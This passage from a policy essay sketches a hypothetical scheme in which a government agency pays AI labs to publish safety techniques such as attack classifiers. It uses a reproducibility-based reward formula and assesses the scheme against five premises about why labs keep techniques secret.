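The following scheme combines features of those above. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tried it. A lab would submit a safety technique to a government agency on these terms:

| Term | Illustration |
|---|---|
| What the lab submits | The method, training code, settings and test results, including what didn't work |
| What the public version leaves out | Classifier weights, exact thresholds and attacks that still succeed |
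| Time to publication | 60 days, while security experts check the text |
| Reproducibility test | Two outside teams rebuild the technique from the public version |
| Reward | $5 million on publication and up to $20 million after the test |
| Licence | Anyone may use the technique for free, and the promise also binds anyone who later buys the lab's patents |

The lab and the outside teams would apply the technique to the same freely available model. The reward would depend on how much of the lab's improvement the teams could reproduce:

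reward = $5 million + $20 million × (teams' improvement / lab's improvement)

Suppose the lab's classifier cuts the share of successful attacks from 40% to 4%, an improvement of 36 percentage points. The outside teams get it down to 13%, an improvement of 27 points. That is three quarters of the lab's improvement, so the lab receives $20 million. If the lab had left out an important setting, the teams would have done worse and the lab would have earned less. The agency would also have to limit how often the classifier refuses harmless requests, because otherwise a classifier that blocked everything would earn the full amount.

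The original proposal's first premise was that labs withhold useful techniques. The scheme can work even if this is uncommon, because the agency pays only for what it receives, but it would waste money on techniques that labs would have published anyway. Anthropic could have collected $20 million for classifier papers that it published without payment. The agency couldn't easily avoid this waste by paying extra for old secrets, because labs would then have a reason to delay publishing.

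The second premise was that labs keep techniques secret to protect an advantage. Money can make up for a lost advantage, but it wouldn't persuade a lab that feared speeding up competitors' research, and it might not persuade one that wanted to hide an embarrassing result. Leaving sensitive details out of the public version would partly address the worry about attackers.

Whether the reward is worth more than secrecy, the third premise, depends on the technique. By the earlier formula for the value of secrecy, V / (0.6 + λ), a lab whose rivals would take ten years to find its technique would accept $20 million only if its advantage was worth less than $14 million a year. If rivals would take one year, the limit rises to $32 million a year. Like a patent, the reward attracts techniques that rivals would soon have found anyway, and a lab with billions of dollars in revenue would still keep its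 most valuable methods secret. But unlike a patent holder, the lab doesn't need to catch anyone using its technique, so the scheme could work for refusal training as well as for classifiers.

The reproducibility test directly addresses the fourth premise, that readers can learn from what the lab publishes. Tests on a small model would be affordable, but they might not show whether the technique works on a much larger one.

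The fifth premise was that a right to exclude wouldn't prevent more safe use than publication enables, but this lab would have no such right. Publication could still do harm by encouraging developers to release riskier systems. The agency would have to consider that risk before publishing, and would need the power to refuse a technique that made models much more capable as well as safer.
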